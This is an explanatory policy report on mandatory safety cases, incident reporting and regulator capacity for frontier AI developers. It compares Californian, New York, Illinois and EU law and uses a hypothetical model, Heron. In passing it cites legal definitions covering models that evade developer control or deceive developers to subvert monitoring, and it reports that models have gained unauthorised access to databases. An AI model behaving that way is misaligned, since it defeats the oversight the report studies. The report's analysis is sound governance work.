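# Mandatory safety cases and incident reports for frontier AI developers, and the regulator capacity they depend on

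## What safety cases and incident reports are, and what they are meant to achieve

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require them to disclose how they manage severe risks, such as large cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons, and to report serious incidents to an authority. Some proposals would also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. An incident report describes, for an authority, an event in which a model caused harm or a safeguard failed. The nuclear power and aviation industries have used both for decades.

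Safety cases and incident reports both respond to an imbalance of information. The developer built the model, ran the tests and can watch how customers use it, so it knows most about what might go wrong. The regulator knows only what the company tells it or what it can find out for itself, and much of the harm would fall on people who never dealt with the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as an attempt to work with this imbalance. The companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims.

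Verification is hardest for models that a company uses only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator has no independent way to establish which of these models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. A regulator that does not know about a model cannot assess whether the law covers it. Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute for legal duties here. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, depends on it, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that it guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

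### One release and its documents

A hypothetical release helps distinguish the documents. A developer called Larkfield has trained a model called Heron and wants to offer it to anyone with a free online account. Heron writes software well, and Larkfield's staff worry most that it could help an unskilled person break into computer networks.

Larkfield had a safety framework before Heron existed. The framework is the company's standing description of how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. It might require extra safeguards before the release of any model able to guide a beginner through a serious network attack.

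The risk assessment identifies what could go wrong with Heron in particular. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) set out the usual steps in safety engineering: identify the hazards, assess and control them, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and document the result. They argue that a safety case has to rest on this work and reflect it.

A model report gives one model's test results, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. It is similar to the "model cards" and "system cards" that developers already publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists these cards among the existing ways of documenting training data, test results and intended uses. Heron's model report might give the model's scores on forty hacking exercises and include a paragraph on why Larkfield considers them reassuring.

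That paragraph would be far too little for a safety case. Clymer and other researchers had already proposed safety cases for advanced AI when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) made a general argument for borrowing the idea from older industries. On its account, a safety case must argue for an outcome and explain why the evidence is enough, unlike a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice. The paper's illustrative target is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Larkfield could try to meet such a target with an inability argument, which holds that Heron lacks the capability to cause the harm. It would also have to specify the conditions under which the argument holds: access only through the website, monitoring switched on, and a margin for the extra ability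 users will gain by connecting Heron to better tools. Larkfield would need a new case once that margin was used up.

The safety case must also defend the framework. Suppose Larkfield shows beyond doubt that Heron falls below the framework's threshold for dangerous hacking skill. If the threshold is too high, Larkfield has shown only that it followed its own policy. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask the developer to justify the threshold and to argue that a model below it is safe enough to release in the chosen way.

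In an audit, someone independent of the work checks whether the records are accurate and whether the company did what it promised. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield ran all forty exercises and reported every score correctly without judging whether they were the right exercises. In an external review, people who do not work for the developer make that judgement by assessing the argument itself. In practice the two overlap. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), if a project has an Independent Safety Auditor, the auditor reviews the report on the safety case before anyone authorises it, and the report includes the auditor's observations.

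### What a safety case is for

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before that, as Buhl and colleagues recount, assurance in industries such as energy and petrochemicals mostly meant following specific design rules, and critics objected that a company could obey every rule without examining its own system as a whole. The oldest purpose of a safety case is to make companies think about their whole system. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, quotes Lord Cullen's conclusion from a rail crash inquiry that such regimes should "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks."

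Writing the argument down helps because it exposes steps that were taken for granted. Larkfield's claim that Heron cannot guide a beginner through an attack depends on its testers having tried hard to make Heron do so. A safety case states that assumption explicitly, which a table of scores does not, so a reviewer can ask how many hours the testers spent and which tools they gave the model.

A safety case also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly otherwise. If a regulator had doubts about Heron, Larkfield would have to show that it is safe enough, and the regulator would not have to prove it dangerous. This suits a field in which officials could hardly write adequate technical rules, since even experts have little confidence about which precise measures work. The company also remains responsible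 for safety afterwards. The ASEMS guidance explicitly says that complying with a regulator does not transfer a project's safety responsibilities to the regulator.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this shift has drawbacks. The regulator's most demanding work moves from writing specific rules to judging safety cases. Each review is tailored to the case and partly subjective, so a poor case may pass. A regulator that never has to work out good practice for itself may also come to rely on the industry's account of it.

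The third purpose is to inform a decision. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and someone with authority decides whether to go ahead. The process is meaningful only if that person can decide not to. The ASEMS guidance treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion, and one that a project should reach early, before it has spent too much on a design that will never be acceptable.

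Feakins and colleagues argue that most writing on AI safety cases misses this point about timing, because it treats the case as a justification that the developer puts together once the model is finished. Aerospace engineers base their case for an aircraft's safety on decisions they made throughout its development, and test results are only one part of it. If Larkfield waits until a month before launch to consider whether its model is safe, it can still add safeguards, delay or cancel, but it can no longer change the model's training data or design. The criticism seems fair when applied to Buhl and colleagues, who mention the whole life of a system but use deployment as their main example.

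Finally, a safety case records the reasons for safety decisions, so they remain available after staff leave. Buhl and colleagues add that after an accident, a regulator could read the case to judge whether the developer had been negligent in releasing the model.

Despite their long history, it is uncertain how well these measures work. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, partly because such evidence is hard to gather when accidents are rare. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but critics argue that adequate ones are so hard to write and review that the usual result is false assurance.

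### What an incident report is for

Some failures will appear only in use, however good the safety case. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks of frontier models depend so heavily on context that testing before release can only partly address them. Some failures will be near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents to include both events that caused harm and events that could have, with no minimum severity. The laws vary, and some exclude most near misses.

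Suppose that two months after Heron's release, a hobbyist connects it to a free set of hacking tools and gets into a hospital's network. Hospital staff notice and cut the connection before anything breaks. Larkfield's monitoring misses the episode, and the company learns of it from the hospital. It is realistic for a developer to learn of an incident from people rather than from its monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

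The most urgent use of a report on this event is to warn others. Other hospitals can look for the same pattern of intrusion, and other developers can check whether their models do the same with the same tools. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's law, includes warning users among the aims of incident reporting, along with narrowing the information gap between government and industry and coordinating a response. An incident report can also help to find the cause, though that takes longer. The fault may lie in the tools, Heron's training, the monitoring, or some combination that nobody had tried. The report can also show where the safety case was wrong and help to hold someone to account.

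Learning and accountability conflict, because an engineer who may be fined for what a voluntary report reveals has a good reason not to send it. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that systems serving both goals are rare. They suggest running separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for lessons and another through which citizens can trigger an audit. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on what AI incident reports are supposed to do, and their purpose determines what goes into them. A one-page report is enough to flag the hospital break-in for investigation, but to explain it, an investigator needs logs of what the hobbyist typed and what Heron did at each step.

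### How the two fit together

A safety case contains predictions that incidents can test. Larkfield predicted in its safety case that a beginner could not use Heron to break into a defended network, even with better tools. That prediction failed in the hospital incident, and the right response depends on why. The testers may never have tried that set of tools, or the margin for improvement may have been too small. The hobbyist may also not have been a beginner, in which case the claim about Heron's ability may still hold, but the claim about monitoring does not.

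The ASEMS guidance for defence projects treats information from accidents as a reason to revise a safety case. Evidence that undermines an accepted argument calls the validity of the whole case into question. Depending on the damage, the project should gather more evidence, make repairs or take the system out of service. People are also supposed to try to refute the case throughout the system's life, without waiting for an accident.

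A period without failures is much weaker evidence about risk than a failure is. If Larkfield claims a yearly risk of catastrophe of one in ten million, a year without one does almost nothing to support the claim, because such a year would also be likely if the risk were one in a thousand. Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than disasters and test the smaller claims about skill, tools and monitoring on which the large claim rests. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

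### Who gets to read them

Larkfield could publish its safety case. Academics, rivals and journalists could then look for mistakes at no cost to the state. But a full account of which attacks the monitoring misses would also help attackers, so the company would remove that account before publishing.

Confidential filing avoids that difficulty because only an authority receives the document. California and New York require large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries on catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. But if nobody at the authority can read a filing critically, nobody outside the company will. As a middle course, Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers share details of how they train their models with government only, and share information on risks and safeguards with other participating developers and independent experts as well as government.

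Larkfield is free to launch if it only has to publish its safety case or file it confidentially, but if it has to file for approval, it must wait for the regulator's answer. Regulators of British nuclear sites, petrochemical plants and railways have had to accept a safety case before granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues left open whether AI regulation should go that far. They suggested that governments might begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases, but without giving regulators the power to penalise developers or restrict deployment. Officials could then gain experience reviewing safety cases and ask for stronger powers if the evidence supported them.

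### The regulator's side

Regulatory capacity is the expertise, staff, time, access, legal powers and independence that let a regulator judge a report and act on it. Kolt and colleagues listed similar requirements for any government body that receives developers' reports, and added the ability to protect sensitive information. They called the combination a new "muscle" that governments would have to build. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls capacity "probably fundamental" to any regime that must keep up with changing technology.

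Regulators may receive safety cases and incident reports without having the capacity to scrutinize them. A developer that doesn't expect close questioning has little reason to look for problems, and its safety case can turn into what Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, called "paper safety": documents that say a system is safe while its real hazards go unexamined. Feakins and colleagues fear that this could happen with AI safety cases. Legal powers alone may not prevent it. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2026, but Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that it still works partly from the developers' own criteria, and that developers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing as decisions.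 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that there is a more fundamental limit, because disclosure can cure secrecy but cannot close a gap between what a system can do and what its overseers can understand.

Supporters of disclosure reply that regulators learn by reading filings, and that California's law exists in part to produce evidence that could support later, stricter rules. If they are right, a government can require the documents first and build its capacity by reading them. The risk is that regulators don't learn this way, and companies get used to writing for readers who cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one.

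## What developers must disclose today, to whom, and with what penalties

In December 2026, two sets of binding rules apply to frontier AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027.

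The three state laws share most of their wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as a common template that has become a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models in every state. The EU AI Act sets out short, general duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security, explains in detail how a company can meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and it may receive more requests for information.

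### The reasoning behind California's law

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models. After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025. The group's "trust but verify" approach responded to what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. If companies disclosed evidence and others checked it, lawmakers would have a basis for better rules later.

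California's legislature weakened the oversight provisions of SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes lawmakers made in response to opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also made risk assessments of internally used models confidential instead of public. According to the committee, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and requires them only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

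New York's law changed in a similar way. The governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendment also repealed a rule that would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and no state law now contains such a rule.

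### The four regimes compared

The table follows the legal texts. For the EU, it combines the Act with the Code, which contains most of the detail.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
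| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of models on the EU market trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
| **Documents due** | Safety framework; transparency report on each new model; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | As California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Safety framework; model report |
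| **What is public** | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| **Who receives confidential filings** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | AI Office of the European Commission |
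| **Reportable incidents** | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | As California | As California | Death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
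| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Can the recipient question, test or stop?** | The act gives it no power to demand further evidence, test a model or stop a release | Can make rules requiring more disclosure; no power to test a model or stop a release as unsafe | Can request the audit report, with redactions; no power to test a model or stop a release as unsafe | Can demand documents, evaluate models, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw one |

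The three state laws require even developers below the revenue threshold to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents. But the laws' main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that misses an incident deadline faces no fine under those clauses.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53's framework, its risk assessments and its internal-use summaries all concern "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines how much a company must disclose. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The model must also do one of the following:

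- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer of the model Heron, worries most that Heron will help an unskilled person break into computer networks. If that person directs the attack throughout, it falls outside the definition, even if it causes $2 billion of damage. Help with a biological weapon counts even when a human is in charge. It is less clear whether the definition covers a cyberattack in which a person types one instruction and leaves Heron to do the rest. SB 53 does not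 define "meaningful", so Larkfield's lawyers would have to guess.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. In the hospital break-in described earlier, a hobbyist connected Heron to a free set of hacking tools, and Larkfield might argue that the harm came mainly from the tools. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

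New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU Code covers more risks. According to Kodama and Chen, it includes harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out, and offensive cyber capabilities in general, without California's condition about human oversight. Larkfield would therefore have to address its main worry about Heron in its European documents, but not necessarily in its Californian ones.

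The training threshold can also become outdated as methods change. SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the definitions of covered models and developers, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered.

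### Which incidents a company must report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. A third is loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury.

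The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. No harm is required, but deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This clause is the only one that covers near misses, and it covers few of them.

If a thief copied Heron's weights and nobody was hurt, Larkfield would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states, even though the thief could then run Heron without safeguards. The EU Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach that includes the theft of model weights within five days. The hospital break-in would probably also fall outside the state definitions, because nobody was injured and Heron did not deceive Larkfield. Under the EU Code, Larkfield would have to decide whether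 the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach. Ziosi and colleagues, who support California's approach, note that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, and conclude that California still needs to ensure government receives enough information on serious incidents.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company in New York therefore cannot gain time by delaying its formal determination. Illinois's deadline also runs from reasonable belief.

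Early reports will often contain little detail. The state laws require the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. California's and New York's forms must also include whether the incident involved internal use. A company that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. State reports can alert an authority that something has happened, but only the European reports are designed to explain it. The Code requires them to include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns found in monitoring, and the corrective measures taken or recommended. Kodama and Chen add that a signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

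Members of the public can report incidents to the state bodies too. The California office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Its portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. The state exempts both from its public records law. The public will see only a yearly report of anonymised, combined information, due in California from January 2027, in New York from January 2028 and in Illinois by January 2029.

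### Models that never leave the company

Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. If Larkfield trains a stronger version of Heron and lets only its own engineers use it, the company does not have to publish a transparency report on that version. Its framework must still describe how Larkfield assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

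The other safeguard is a confidential summary, due every three months, of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The word "any" means that Larkfield must summarise whatever assessments it has made, but the clause does not specify how often it must make them, what they must cover or how much detail the summary needs. Those choices depend on Larkfield's own framework, which the law requires it to follow. Larkfield may replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the California office in writing, but in New York and Illinois the authority must agree to the change.

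A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, even in a brief summary. The exception covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief in a badly reasoned claim would not be a defence. But the Attorney General would need to know the facts behind a summary to bring such a case, and the summary does not come with the assessment it is based on.

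Employees could supply those facts. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on any investigation. The channel is in the text of SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an Illinois addition.

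### What New York and Illinois add

New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of ten subjects, such as its danger thresholds and its security, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" the same ten. The difference in wording may matter little without enforcement.

New York's rulemaking power could matter more. The office in the Department of Financial Services may consider requiring companies to submit further reports, including information gathered after an incident, and to send it their frameworks directly. It could therefore correct some of the weaknesses described above without waiting for the legislature. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules only to recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reporting.

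New York and Illinois also make large developers register. From January 2027, these developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact people rather than safety, although the requirement to file it resembles a licence. Each state's authority can fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The companies share the cost of administering each law, which gives both authorities funding that SB 53 does not provide.

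Illinois's largest addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the developer must hire. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The audit requirement applies from January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

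The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the disclosure section of the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor need not judge whether Larkfield set its threshold for dangerous hacking skill too high. Larkfield must send the state a redacted copy of the report, and the law allows redactions even when the agency or the Attorney General asks for access.

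### Does any law require a safety case?

None of the four regimes requires a full safety case by name or in substance.

The state laws fall far short of requiring a safety case. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its framework. It does not have to conclude that the risk is acceptable or explain why. If Larkfield's framework set no limit on the risk it would tolerate, Larkfield could report a troubling result accurately and release Heron anyway without breaking SB 53.

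A developer can, however, bind itself to do more than the law requires. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and failing to do so is a violation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 provides for safety case reviews before external launches once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. Such a commitment becomes enforceable in California when a company includes it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. The company can later weaken the commitment if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

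The EU model report comes closest to a safety case because it includes central elements of one. Under the Code, a signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed. It must also identify reasonably foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification, and describe how it decided to proceed. For Heron, Larkfield would have to explain why its test results leave enough room for users who connect the model to better tools, and say what new evidence would overturn that judgement.

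The Code lets developers define the risk levels against which they judge their own models, although they must justify how they will decide what is acceptable. It does not prescribe a structure that links each claim to its evidence, so a reviewer may have to reconstruct the argument from a long report. A company also does not have to wait for the AI Office to accept its reasoning before releasing a model, whereas a British nuclear operator must wait for its regulator.

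The Act itself requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The detailed duty to justify the risks comes from the Code, which a company can decline to sign. No law in force therefore demands a full safety case, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all agreed to give the AI Office an argument for their models' safety.

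The Code also provides for some of the evidence that such an argument needs. Signatories are to use qualified independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Where the risk requires it and security allows, they may also need a version of the model with few safeguards and a view of its internal activity. The state laws require a company only to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose the extent to which evaluators took part. A company could lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part, unless its framework had promised otherwise.

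### What the authorities can do with a report

An official at California's Office of Emergency Services who reads a worrying incident report can pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 does not let the official require Larkfield to answer questions, hand over test logs or provide access to Heron. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty only if a developer breaches the law's own duties, which releasing a dangerous model does not in itself do. Breaches include failing to produce a required document, making a misleading statement or breaking a commitment in the developer's framework.

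Under the AI Act, the AI Office may request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through its API or source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The penalties differ just as much. For a developer with yearly turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be €600 million. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty in California would be about 0.005% of that revenue. Penalties for multiple violations can add up, and a public lawsuit may harm the company more than the fine. Still, a company of that size would have little financial reason to delay a profitable release to avoid a single state penalty.

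### Voluntary arrangements and the federal challenge

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the state laws, and the federal government's access to frontier models has depended largely on companies' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on companies' cooperation.

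Voluntary promises can go further than legal duties. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. None of the three state laws directly requires companies to hold back a model in that situation. But no authority can fine a company for breaking the Seoul promise unless the company repeats it in a framework that SB 53 makes binding.

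The federal government has meanwhile opposed state regulation. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute; that would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. After the order, New York amended its law and Illinois passed its own. The Associated Press reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead*, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks.

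The state laws already let federal rules replace them in some cases. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where SB 53 strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In California and New York, a developer can also meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least substantially equivalent. In Illinois, a federal standard can replace the state law only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

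## How a safety case argues that a model is safe enough

Companies that sign the EU Code must justify the risks of their models to the AI Office, but they choose how to set out the argument. Safety engineers have had conventions for writing such arguments since the 1990s. A reader who knows these conventions can find any doubtful step in a long safety case and ask about it.

### The parts of the argument

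The top claim is the conclusion that the developer wants the reader to accept. For Heron, Larkfield might write, "Offering Heron through our website does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk." The context specifies which version of Heron the claim covers, who can use it, what monitoring is running, and what "unacceptable" means. If Larkfield offered Heron as a free download, it would need a new argument, because it could no longer switch off every copy.

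Nobody can test a claim this broad directly, so the developer divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again, until each is specific enough to check against evidence such as test logs or an expert review. For example, "Heron cannot help beginners" is still too vague, so the developer would break it down further into claims such as "Heron scored below the level of a junior security worker on these exercises."

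The cyber-risk template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to measure with a similar one that is easier to measure, as when Larkfield moves from "Heron is bad at finding flaws in real software" to "Heron failed these exercises". Each step needs a side-claim to justify it, either that the parts cover the whole claim or that the exercises resemble real software. Side-claims deserve close attention because a writer can easily leave them out. An assumption is a statement that the developer openly leaves unsupported.

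A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or its support. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Suppose Larkfield cites Heron's failure in the exercises as evidence that it cannot find serious software flaws. A researcher who gets Heron to find one has rebutted the claim. A reviewer who discovers that the scoring program recorded successes as failures has undermined the evidence. A reviewer who shows that the scores are right but the exercises were much harder than breaking into a typical hospital network has undercut the inference from the scores to the claim.

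### Two ways of drawing it

Researchers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines the notation's symbols. Rectangles hold claims, which the standard calls goals. Parallelograms hold the strategy that connects a goal to its sub-goals, circles refer to evidence, and ovals marked "A" hold assumptions. Solid-headed arrows show support, and hollow-headed arrows point to context. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the writer has not yet developed.

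Adelard developed a simpler notation, described in its *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, that has only the three elements in its name. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, an argument explains the approach to supporting the claim, and evidence is a reference to something like a reliability report. Writers may leave out the argument when the approach is straightforward. Goemans and colleagues chose this notation because newcomers find it easier to read.

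The same argument can be written in either notation, but neither notation makes the argument valid or its premises true. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth, and Haddon-Cave criticised consultants for producing huge charts that became an end in themselves. Defeaters can help to expose weaknesses in a chart's argument. In a formal description of GSN published by fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater can challenge any element of the chart, including its context and assumptions.

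### An inability argument for cyber misuse

The template by Goemans and colleagues is for an inability argument, which has to hold even without safeguards. They chose inability because it is the simplest kind of argument, and cyber misuse because researchers understand it fairly well. Applied to Heron, the template would look like this in outline:

- Offering Heron through the website does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
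  - Heron would not make attackers who use known methods more capable, even without safeguards.
    - Heron cannot help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. (Similar claims cover other attackers, methods and targets.)
      - Heron scored below the danger level on test tasks.
      - The tasks and the danger level are good stand-ins for real attacks.
      - The testers drew out Heron's full ability.
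  - Heron poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

Larkfield begins by listing the ways harm could occur. Each entry, or risk model, combines an attacker, a method and a target. The template ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced state. A "technical non-expert" might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Heron gives this person "uplift" if it lets them perform like someone in a higher tier, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of experience.

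Larkfield must test at least the easiest risk models, which require the least capability from Heron. Goemans and colleagues reason that if Heron cannot help with these, it is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This inference is open to doubt, because a model whose advice a beginner cannot follow might still save an expert months of work. A criminal who uses Heron to run a thousand attacks instead of ten also does not move up a tier, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs to cover the scale and frequency of attacks. The defeater they name at this step is that Larkfield's list may omit attack methods kept secret for national security. Working with government cybersecurity agencies would reduce this problem.

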